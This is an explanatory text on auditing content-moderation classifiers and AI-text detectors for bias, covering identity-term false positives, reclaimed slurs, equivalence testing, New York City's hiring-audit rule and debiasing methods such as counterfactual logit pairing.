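Part of this may come from how the researchers interpreted Google's output. Google scores texts for topics as well as harms, and the audit lists "religion & belief", "health" and "finance" among Google's categories. The researchers chose the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. If they included the topic categories, a text could count as flagged just for discussing Judaism or a disability. The words that contributed most to Google's false positives included "mormon", "christians" and "tax", which fits this explanation.

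The paper reports no reply from the providers. Google's documentation already told customers not to "depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

### Tracing a score to a single word

To test whether identity terms themselves raised the scores, the researchers matched 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian", and swapped the matched terms. This gave 25,738 pairs of texts from the 2018 template set and 9,190 from HateXplain. They then compared the scores within each pair, using a version of Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis.

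Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and both datasets. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher than its counterpart on average, but "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. Amazon's service had the largest gaps for Muslim and Jewish terms, though these disappeared in hateful sentences. Gaps were generally smaller in hateful sentences, probably because the other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall.

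Terms for Asian and Latino people often scored lower than "white". Lower scores could mean that a service wrongly flags fewer harmless texts about these groups but misses more abuse of them. The Latino result is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced "latino" with "white man", which changes the ethnicity and also adds a word for gender.

The real posts provide little evidence about harmless text. In HateXplain, 97% of the sentences with Muslim terms were hateful, leaving only about 120 harmless ones. About 11 harmless sentences contained Latino terms.

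According to the paper's summary, the services rely on words such as "black", but swapping "black" for "white" changed the average score only slightly. Across the five services, "Being Black is fun" averaged 0.31 and "Being White is fun" averaged 0.33. Both words could still raise the score by similar amounts, which this comparison would not show, as in the earlier example of the nurses.

The researchers therefore also estimated how much each word contributed by hiding words and recording how the score changed. They used Shapley values, which average a word's effect over different combinations of the other words. Suppose a service scores "Gay teachers" at 0.45, "gay" alone at 0.55, "teachers" alone at 0.05, and the text with both words hidden at 0.05. Revealing "gay" first adds 0.50 and revealing it second adds 0.40, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The value for "teachers" is −0.05,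 and the two values add up to 0.40, the total increase when both words are revealed.

Because this takes many queries per sentence, the researchers analysed only texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen that a service had misclassified. "Gay", "muslim" and "chinese" were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. For Google, 26 of the top 50 words were identity terms. "Black" was in Perspective's top five.

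This is good evidence that identity terms contributed to many of the errors, but weak evidence about "black" specifically. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen sentences, or about 47, and its top five words also included "are". Nearly all of these sentences mention some group, so identity terms were more likely than most words to appear on the list. The analysis also left out harmless sentences with "black" that the services classified correctly.

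Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and classified the likely cause of each. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of the causes they assigned to Microsoft's errors, 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google, 15% for OpenAI and 6% for Perspective. They used the Shapley values in these judgments, so these percentages are not independent of the Shapley results. They also thought that some of the flagged texts were hateful, including 13% of the cases for Perspective and 10% for OpenAI.

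### Which harmless texts are suppressed

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at texts that a service should allow. For a service that answers yes or no, they define the suppression of group $i$ as

$$
\text{suppression}_i = \frac{\text{false positive rate for texts about group } i}{\text{false positive rate for all texts}}.
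$$

A value of 2 means the service wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as texts overall. For a service that returns scores, the ratio is based on each acceptable text's highest category score, and is the median for texts about the group divided by the overall median.

A weakness of the median is that it ignores how high the highest scores are. In the earlier example with equal averages, group B's suppression would be only 0.5, even though it has all the false positives at a threshold of 0.5.

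The audit covered Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's services, Meta's open safety classifier Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. It used 543,859 online comments and similar short texts, and 23,722 longer texts of the kind a chatbot might write, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers counted a summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, or the programme had an equivalent rating.

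The table shows the group with the highest suppression for each service.

| Service | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, scores | non-Christian religions, 1.20 | non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| Perspective, scores | LGBT, 1.58 | men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI, scores | non-Christian religions, 3.26 | women, 1.88 |
| OpenAI, flags | non-Christian religions, 2.19 | men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard, flags | white, 2.33 | non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
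| Anthropic, flags | white, 1.97 | men, 2.96 |

OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of the longer texts overall, so a suppression of 5.05 for men means it wrongly flagged about 15% of theirs. Anthropic's rate for men was about 25%. The paper also gives Anthropic an overall false positive rate of 0.6 on short texts, which is inconsistent with the 1.97 for white people, because together they would mean that the system flagged 118% of the harmless texts for that group.

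The results for men may come partly from the mix of texts. About 49% of the longer texts about men came from OpenAI's moderation dataset, compared with 13% of those about women. The rest were film and television summaries, which Proebsting and colleagues suspect are easier to classify. In a regression on all the acceptable texts, for all three systems that return flags, mentioning women increased the odds of a wrong flag more than mentioning men did.

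The largest effect in the same regression was for non-Christian religions. After adjusting for the other identities, the type of text and its length, the odds of a wrong flag were about 3.1 times as high with OpenAI's service, 3.8 times with Anthropic's and 5.4 times with Llama Guard. But the regression did not adjust for the texts' content. The researchers read 50 false positives per service from the short texts, and 42 of OpenAI's and 35 of Anthropic's were about politics. Arguments about Islam or Israel could be harder to classify than other comments, regardless of which religion they mention.

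The 2018 template set provides a check because it uses the same sentences for every group. On those sentences, suppression for non-Christian religions was below 1 for every service except Google's. It was still higher than for Christianity, at 0.85 versus 0.17 for Anthropic and 0.57 versus 0.37 for Perspective. The identity terms therefore had some effect, but the rest of the text probably explains much of the larger gap on natural texts.

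Google's suppression on the templates was 2.16 for both Christian and non-Christian terms. This is what one would expect if the "religion & belief" category responded to religion in general, and it is further evidence that some of Google's apparent errors come from counting topics as violations.

Services also flagged texts about different groups for different reasons. Texts about disability tended to score higher for self-harm, texts about gay or straight people for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. A single toxicity score would combine these categories. Violence was the most common theme among false positives in the longer texts for most services, often in summaries of films with shootings or other action. A service advertised as detecting violence may be working as intended when it flags such a summary, even if the film's rating admits 13-year-olds.

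### Slurs that communities have reclaimed

Some members of a group use a slur for that group to express pride or friendship. The same post may therefore be affectionate from one author and abusive from another, and a classifier given only the text often cannot distinguish the two.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of the affected communities to judge 300 posts, of which 100 contained the n-word, 100 the f-word for gay men, and 100 the b-word for women. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the word refers to, and if the author did not.

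They often disagreed. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Question | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

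Alpha can be close to zero even when most people agree, if nearly all the answers are the same. This may explain the alpha of −0.06, since annotators probably wanted to report most posts in which an outsider used the n-word. But the low values for the other questions suggest real disagreement. In interviews, annotators connected their judgments to their own experiences with the words.

Chance and colleagues then compared Perspective's score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the n-word, the average absolute difference was 0.14 when the author was an outsider and 0.42 when the author was a member. Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. Its scores for the f-word were about equally far from both sets of judgments (0.30 and 0.31), and its scores for the b-word were slightly closer to the judgments about members.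 These differences are not an exact measure of Perspective's accuracy, because its score does not estimate how many people would object to a text.

Perspective also failed to distinguish slurs from other uses of the same words. The anti-gay f-word is British slang for a cigarette, but Perspective scored a post about smoking twenty at once 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if a member of the targeted group had written it.

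The sample is small and unusual. The researchers recruited annotators through organisations for people who work in AI, and chose posts that another classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. The results show that community members can disagree, but not how often they do in general.

### Whether language models handle them better

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same 300 posts to test possible replacements for Perspective. They tested three open safety classifiers (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), OpenAI's moderation model, and four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o. The correct label for each post was the annotators' majority view of whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

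None of the systems agreed reliably with the majority. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. Agreement was highest for the b-word and close to zero or negative for the n-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would be about 59% accurate. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the systems' instructions.

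WildGuard treated every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so this doesn't show that it fails at that job. But a social media site that used it to screen posts would flag all of these. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate.

The systems' low agreement with annotators on the n-word is limited evidence about the systems, because the annotators also disagreed with one another. When Chance and colleagues reduced the annotators' answers to "reclaimed" or "not reclaimed", alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The n-word was therefore the hardest for both systems and annotators. If annotators agree no more than they would by chance, their majority view is partly arbitrary, and even a perfect reader of the posts could not match it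 consistently.

Giving models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some and made others worse. For ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They describe this as a uniform shift that did not help the model tell the two apart, but the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests it helped a little. The added sentence also makes the model more likely to miss real abuse.

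Their results for OpenAI's moderation model need caution. They describe it as answering prompts in words, whereas OpenAI's public service returns scores and flags.

Perspective ranked near the bottom, so the language models were some improvement, but the models tested date from 2024. The best evidence on newer models is Wang and Song's HateCheck study, which suggests they are much better at detecting hate speech in general but still weak on reclaimed slurs.

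### The end of Perspective

Perspective will stop working on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Researchers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Others will still be able to reanalyse those scores after the shutdown, but nobody will be able to test Perspective on new templates or names.

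Jigsaw was unusually open about bias. It published its tests of early versions, and its documentation covers limitations and the choice of a threshold. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, it also used about two million real comments for a public competition. Proebsting and colleagues used the comments in that dataset that people had labeled with the identities mentioned.

Jigsaw's documentation reports AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 on its own test data. *Lost in Moderation* found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw also published, but AUCs between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. A provider's own figures can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to how its classifier handles other kinds of text.

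### What is consistent and what depends on the system

In the template tests, terms for non-Christian religions led to more false positives or higher scores than Christian terms in every system that Proebsting and colleagues tested except Google's. *Lost in Moderation* found that terms for gay people raised scores in all five services it examined. This effect may be limited to purpose-built classifiers, because Llama Guard and Anthropic's model wrongly flagged LGBT terms less often than average in the template tests.

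The group with the worst result varies much more between systems. On the templates, suppression was highest for LGBT terms with Perspective (3.60) and for white people with Anthropic's model (5.15). The result for white people fits the earlier evidence on the word "White".

Systems can also disagree about the same sentence. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with a group and a phrase, usually a hateful one, and some added a call for hostility or violence. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the systems agreed more about groups defined by sexual orientation, race and gender than about those defined by education, class and personal interests. Researchers have studied bias against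 the first three kinds of group most, so developers may have worked harder on them.

Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to label a sentence hateful, while GPT-4o and Perspective did so less readily. When a sentence praised a group but named it with a slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service still treated the slur as harmful, whereas the other systems gave more weight to the praise.

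No system was best on every measure. Perspective had the lowest worst-case suppression but missed the largest share of ToxiGen's hateful sentences. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps when *Lost in Moderation* swapped terms, but most of those pairs came from the 2018 templates, and OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar sentences. In the other audit, its flag-based suppression on those templates was at or near zero for seven of the nine groups, but 1.83 for straight people and 3.59 for LGBT people. On natural short texts, OpenAI's service still flagged harmless comments about non-Christian religions at more than twice the overall rate.

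## What a passed test does and does not show

A classifier usually passes a bias test when the tester finds no statistically significant gap between the mean scores for different terms. The gap may be small, or the test may have been too weak to detect a large one.

Suppose eight templates again give a mean gap of 0.03, but the differences vary more between templates, with a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.0227. The standard error is 0.10/√8 ≈ 0.035, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.11. The interval includes zero, so the classifier passes, even though a true gap of 0.11 fits the data as well as one of −0.05. The earlier classifier had the same mean gap but failed because its differences varied less.

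### How a weak test helps a classifier pass

With a standard deviation of 0.10, a classifier whose true gap is 0.05 would pass about three-quarters of tests with eight templates. A developer can therefore make a pass more likely by using fewer templates. Ethayarajh points out that even a measured gap of zero does not rule out bias in the wider population of texts.

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 AI-text detectors, classifiers that score how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, on 41,743 essays by American school pupils. Pupils wrote all the essays themselves, so every flagged essay is a false positive. No detector's results for the 208 essays by American Indian and Alaska Native pupils differed significantly from its results for the rest, but one had an estimated gap of 0.05. Stowe and colleagues warn that this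 group was too small for the result to count as evidence of no bias.

Stowe and colleagues are less cautious about human readers. Three experts tried to tell human-written texts from machine-written ones, and none showed a statistically significant bias. Stowe and colleagues suggest that people may introduce less bias than detectors do, though they acknowledge the small sample. But the experts' estimated gaps were as large as 0.18, the same as the largest gap for any detector on the same four attributes. Each expert read fewer than 320 texts, so the results may have fallen short of significance only because there was too little data.

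Counting significant results can also mislead when groups differ in size. Seven detectors flagged essays significantly more often when the pupil was a non-White English learner, while only one did so for White English learners. Stowe and colleagues conclude that the bias falls disproportionately on non-White learners. However, there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, so a gap for White learners had to be more than twice as large to reach significance. Comparing the two gaps directly, with a confidence interval for the difference, would give better evidence.

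### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is too large. The tester first fixes an equivalence margin $m$, the largest gap that would be accepted as too small to matter, and then runs two one-sided tests:

1. To rule out a true gap of $-m$ or lower, calculate $t_1 = (\bar d + m)/\mathrm{SE}$.
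2. To rule out a true gap of $m$ or higher, calculate $t_2 = (m - \bar d)/\mathrm{SE}$.
3. Conclude that the gap is within the margin only if both values exceed the one-sided 5% limit, which is 1.895 for eight templates.

In the original eight-template example, the mean gap is 0.03 and the standard error is 0.0080. With a margin of 0.05, $t_1$ is about 10.0 and $t_2$ is about 2.5, so the classifier passes. With a margin of 0.02, $t_2$ is −1.2, so the classifier fails.

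A quicker way to get the same answer is to calculate the 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies between $-m$ and $m$. Here it runs from about 0.015 to 0.045. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% chance of error. If the true gap is at or beyond the margin, the procedure wrongly passes the classifier at most 5% of the time.

| 90% interval | Margin | Is there a gap? | Is it within the margin? |
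|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.02 | Yes | Not established |
| −0.037 to 0.097 | 0.05 | Not established | Not established |
| −0.010 to 0.020 | 0.05 | Not established | Yes |

The first row shows a real gap that is small enough to accept. In the second row, the true gap could be above or below 0.02, so the test does not establish equivalence or show that the gap is too large.

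The classifier in the third row has a standard deviation of 0.10. Its interval extends 0.067 on either side of the estimate, so it would have failed even if the measured gap had been zero. If there were no true gap, it would need about 35 templates to have an 80% chance of passing. A developer who wants to pass an equivalence test therefore has a reason to collect more data.

A tester can also report the smallest margin at which the classifier would pass, which is just over 0.045 in the original example. Readers who would accept a gap of 0.05 and those who would accept only 0.02 can then both use the result.

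To claim that all 20 groups are within the margin, the tester needs every group to pass at the 5% level, but doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. If the claim is false, at least one group is outside the margin, and that group has at most a 5% chance of passing. A tester who instead publishes a list of the groups that passed does need a correction, because each extra group tested is another chance to list one wrongly.

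Equivalence testing does not fix a badly chosen measure. In the earlier example with four jobs, a woman's name lowered the score for engineer by 0.15, but the mean gap was zero. With enough CVs, that model would pass with any margin. The tester should apply the two tests to a measure that matches how the score is used, such as the difference in false positive rates at the operator's threshold.

### Who sets the margin

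The margin depends on how much harm a gap of a given size would do, so it can't be determined by statistics. One way to choose it is to work backwards from the decisions made using the scores. Suppose a site removes comments that score above 0.70, and 2% of harmless comments about a group score between 0.65 and 0.70. If the classifier scored the group's comments 0.05 higher, the site would remove those as well. A site that receives 10,000 harmless comments about the group each month would wrongly remove 200 more. If the operator thinks it could justify at most 50, a margin of 0.05 is too wide. The same margin could be harmless on a site where few comments score near the threshold.

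The developer often knows the classifier best but benefits from a wide margin. The operator knows the threshold and how many texts score near it. Errors harm the people who wrote the texts or are discussed in them, so those people have a good claim to be consulted. Whoever chooses the margin should publish it before the test, because a developer who has seen an interval that ends at 0.045 can easily find reasons to prefer a margin of 0.05.

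A regulator can set one margin for everyone. For generic medicines, regulators commonly require the 90% confidence interval for the drug's absorption to lie between 80% and 125% of the original's. American employers have a looser benchmark, the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

The four-fifths rule can flag tiny differences in selection rates and miss large ones. Fred Oswald of Rice University gives two examples in a comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a web page where New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for hiring software. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% violate the rule despite differing by only half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95%, which are 19 points apart, satisfy it. In the second case, the employer rejects 24% of one group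 and 5% of the other, so one group's rejection rate is nearly five times the other's. A limit on the ratio of rejection rates would have reversed both results.

### How New York City replaced the average score

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law let the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection decide how to calculate bias, and the department later changed its method.

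The first draft of DCWP's rule, from September 2022, compared average scores. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor would divide each group's average score by that of the highest-scoring group. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, objected in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that a ratio of averages is hard to interpret because it ignores how much scores vary. In the institute's example, three tools each give one group an average of 50 and another an average of 44.

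| Standard deviation of scores | Ratio of averages | Difference in standard deviations (*d*) | Ratio of shares above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The institute suggested one possible replacement, *d*, which is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. DCWP chose the measure in the last column. The values in that column assume scores that follow a bell curve and two groups of equal size.

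DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* introduced this measure in December 2022. The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scores above it, and divides that share by the highest share for any group. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) kept the calculation, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

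DCWP attributes the change to issues raised in the public comments but doesn't name them. Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, reports in its blog post *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* that people at the public hearing had questioned the use of averages. It also explains that splitting the scores at the median turns them into passes and fails, which suits a ratio designed for selection rates.

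As the table shows, the new measure changes with the spread of the scores, so it answers the institute's objection. But it does not reflect how far a candidate's score is above or below the median. In the following examples, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job.

| Men's scores | Women's scores | Ratio of averages | Ratio of shares above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 score 52, 40 score 48 | 40 score 52, 60 score 48 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
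| 50 score 90, 50 score 40 | 50 score 60, 50 score 40 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

In the first example, the men average 50.4 and the women 49.6, a difference that might not matter to an employer who reads the scores as rough guidance. The old formula gives a ratio near 1, but the new one gives less than four-fifths. In the second example, half of each group scores above the median, so the new ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews the top quarter of the candidates would interview only men.

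The city specified which statistic an audit must report, but not how large a difference is acceptable. DCWP also set no requirement for statistical significance. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, explains that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can therefore publish a bad result and still comply with Local Law 144.

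The rule also does not require confidence intervals, even for very small groups. One of the final rule's examples includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom (75%) score above the median. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 30% to 95%. If one of those three had scored below the median, the group's ratio would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.67. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4% of the example's 168 candidates.

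An audit can also miss discrimination by pooling data from different kinds of jobs. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Parity audited hiring tools, warned in a comment to DCWP that a tool could be fair for nursing jobs and discriminate in engineering, yet pass the four-fifths rule when an auditor pools the two. The city's answers allow an employer to rely on pooled data from companies that hire for different positions, if the employer contributes its own data or is using the tool for the first time. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass audits while discriminating by race and role.

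New York's audits use the scores of real applicants, so they can detect effects of writing style that a test with swapped names would miss. But like other comparisons of natural texts, they can't separate bias in the tool from differences between applicants.

### Bias that no trigger word sets off

Wang notes that a confidence interval covers only a specific quantity and a specific way of sampling. Even 10,000 templates about relatives would therefore provide no evidence about how a classifier treats a dialect. The best-known evidence of dialect bias comes from two 2019 studies of hate-speech classifiers. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators had rated tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets, and that classifiers trained on those ratings learned the same tendency. Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on several sets of labelled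 tweets, then compared their mean predictions for tweets grouped by dialect instead of by trigger word. The classifiers generally predicted more hate and abuse for tweets in African American English than for those in standard American English. Since these were natural tweets, differences in content could explain part of the gap.

AI-text detectors provide newer evidence. Pupils rarely state in an essay whether they are learning English, so there is often no word to swap. Stowe and colleagues instead compared mean scores between groups of authors. They then fitted a regression for each detector, adjusting for the other attributes and for the essay's length and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model. For 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and attribute, the effect was statistically significant and accounted for more than 5% of what the regression explained.

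| Attribute | Detectors with such an effect | Whose essays scored as more machine-like |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 of 16 | Girls' |
| Race or ethnicity | 2 of 16 | White pupils' in one, non-White pupils' in the other |
| Learning English | 4 of 16 | Learners' in all four |
| Economic status | 5 of 16 | Better-off pupils' in three, disadvantaged pupils' in two |

Only the effect of being an English learner has a consistent direction, and even that effect is usually small. Its direction matches an earlier study by Liang and colleagues (2023), in which detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native speakers, although Stowe and colleagues note that the earlier study used only 179 essays.

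Many detectors treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing, and people who are learning a language tend to write more predictably. Adjusting for perplexity may therefore hide some of the bias, as adjusting for a name's frequency can. Adjustment can also reverse a result. RADAR, one of the 16 detectors, gave White pupils' essays a mean score 0.049 higher than other pupils' essays, but its race effect had the opposite sign in the regression.

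Desklib, the most accurate detector, shows both the value and the limits of an equivalence test. Its raw gaps were between 0.001 and 0.007 for all four attributes. If the essays are independent, Desklib would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 on every attribute, because there are so many essays and scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.5. Two of its regression coefficients were still statistically significant.

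Desklib did much worse on short, informal texts. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested it and three other detectors on human-written texts in three varieties of English. The table shows the share of these texts that each detector wrongly flagged as machine-written.

| Detector | African American English | Singaporean English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 80% | 74% | 65% |
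| E5 | 29% | 65% | 3% |
| RADAR | 48% | 75% | 28% |
| ZipPy | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The three sets of texts come from different collections, so the gaps may partly reflect differences in length or topic. A second comparison controls for these better by pairing sentences in Gen Z slang with standard English sentences that have the same meaning. Desklib wrongly flagged 88% of the slang versions and 59% of the standard ones, while E5 wrongly flagged 96% and 45%. A test based on a list of identity terms would not have detected this difference, because neither version needs to mention a group.

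ZipPy had almost no gap between dialects, but it also missed nearly all the machine-written texts in those dialects. A classifier that gives every text the same score passes any test for differences between groups. O'Sullivan made the same point about hiring tools that are equally useless for everyone. A bias result should therefore be reported with an accuracy figure.

Even for essays, the results differ between studies. Basu and colleagues found that Desklib flagged 23% of essays by pupils learning English and 15% of those by other pupils, whereas the mean gap in Stowe and colleagues' data was only 0.001. Both studies used essays from the same collection, though Stowe and colleagues added others. Different thresholds may partly explain the disagreement, since Basu and colleagues used the default setting, while Stowe and colleagues chose their own to balance the two kinds of error. A school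 that uses Desklib at its default setting should give more weight to Basu and colleagues' figures.

### Whether a test can certify the absence of bias

Some people argue that one reliable gap is enough to show that a classifier is biased, but that no number of passed tests can show it is unbiased, because there is always another name, dialect or kind of sentence to try. Desklib's small gaps on school essays, for example, did not predict its results on slang.

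The reply is that the same objection applies to every claim that something is absent or small, including the claim that a generic medicine works like the original. Regulators approve the medicine because the claim is limited. It specifies a measure, a margin, a population and an error rate. A tester can make the same kind of claim about a classifier:

> In short English remarks about relatives, the average scores for female and male terms differ by less than 0.05. We fixed this margin before testing three pairs of terms in eight templates. Our method wrongly supports such a claim at most 5% of the time.

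If a classifier scores "my mother" higher than "my father" in eight templates, that does not show a general bias against women, just as a pass would not show that there is none.

A passed test can support a limited claim, but template tests don't fully meet the conditions for one, because hand-written templates are not a random sample of any population. An operator can do better by randomly sampling the texts its classifier receives and swapping the demographic or role terms in them. The claim then covers a real population, such as the comments posted on one site in October that mention a relative.

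To cover dialect, the operator also needs labeled natural texts in each dialect and a separate margin for the difference in error rates. A large enough sample can support a claim such as "a difference of less than two percentage points in wrongful removals on this site", but no test can support a claim of "no bias". The supported claim holds only for similar texts and the version of the classifier that the operator tested. New York's audits expire after a year, but a developer may update a classifier much sooner.

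## Correcting a bias and testing again

A developer who finds a bias can change the training data, the training method or the scores the classifier produces. With a general-purpose language model, the developer can also change the instructions or edit the model's internal calculations. Most of these corrections shrink the gap in mean scores on the original test, but they are less reliable on new terms and sentences, and several add other kinds of errors.

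### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues studied a toxicity classifier that had learned from too few harmless comments with words like "gay". For each of the most skewed terms, they added harmless passages until the proportion of texts with that term that were toxic matched the proportion in the whole dataset. They balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short and this type of classifier is sensitive to length.

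The researchers took the passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, so the passages didn't need labelling. They then checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 passages, which enlarged the training data by 3.6%. Most were probably added to balance the word "gay". By the same rough arithmetic as before, about 370 toxic comments contained the word, so balancing it would take about 3,200 harmless passages.

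Extra text of any kind might have improved the classifier, so the researchers also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained each version ten times.

| Measure | Original | Balanced passages added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on the templates | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
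| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |

The balanced passages reduced the false positive measure by 29% and the false negative measure by 16%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. The random passages reduced neither, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. But much of the bias remained. If the sums cover all ten training runs, as seems likely, a term's false positive rate still differed from the overall rate by about 10 percentage points on average, down from about 14.5.

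This correction helps only with the terms on the developer's list, and encyclopedia prose is a poor substitute for harmless online comments. A developer who has no suitable text to add can instead give more weight in training to the rare examples already in the data. When Surana did this, harmless comments about every group ranked better against toxic comments in general, but toxic comments about the groups ranked worse against harmless comments in general. For toxic comments about white people, the BNSP AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.830. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rate for comments about white people went from 19.9 to 21.7 percentage points above the rate for comments that mention no group.

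Surana also tried Group DRO, a training method that keeps increasing the weight of whichever group has the largest errors. Calibration became about equal across groups, but only because it became much worse for all of them. The average calibration error for comments that mention no group rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

### Hiding, swapping and pairing the terms

Garg and colleagues kept the training comments and changed what the classifier could learn from them. They compared three methods:

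- **Hiding** replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder.
- **Swapping**, or counterfactual augmentation, adds copies of the training comments with a different identity term and the original label.
- **Pairing**, or counterfactual logit pairing, penalises the classifier during training when a comment and its swapped copy get different scores.

With pairing, training minimises

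$$
\sum_{x} J\bigl(s(x), y\bigr) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\bigl|g(x) - g(x')\bigr| .
$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary penalty for a wrong score on comment $x$ with correct label $y$, and $x'$ is a copy of $x$ with its identity terms swapped at random. The logit $g(x) = \ln\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}$ is the score on a scale without limits. The original classifier's scores of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" and 0.02 for "Some people are straight" have logits of 3.89 and −3.89, a difference of 7.78. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how heavily such differences are weighted relative to accuracy.

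The researchers used 35 identity terms for the corrections and held back others to see whether the effect would extend to them. The table shows the average absolute change in score when they swapped terms in harmless texts.

| Method | Training terms, real comments | Training terms, templates | Held-back terms, real comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Hiding | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
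| Swapping | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Pairing, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.084 |
| Pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

With $\lambda = 5$, pairing removed 99% of the effect for the training terms but only 16% for the held-back ones. Hiding changed nothing for terms outside the list, and swapping made the results on the templates worse. The AUC on ordinary comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so it did not reflect these differences.

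Equal scores can also all be too high. After hiding, the sentences about gay, straight, Jewish and Muslim people all scored 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, the original classifier flagged one of these four harmless sentences, and the corrected one flagged all four. The placeholder had taken on the toxic associations of the words it replaced, and scored 0.54 on its own. With pairing at $\lambda = 5$, all four sentences scored about 0.14.

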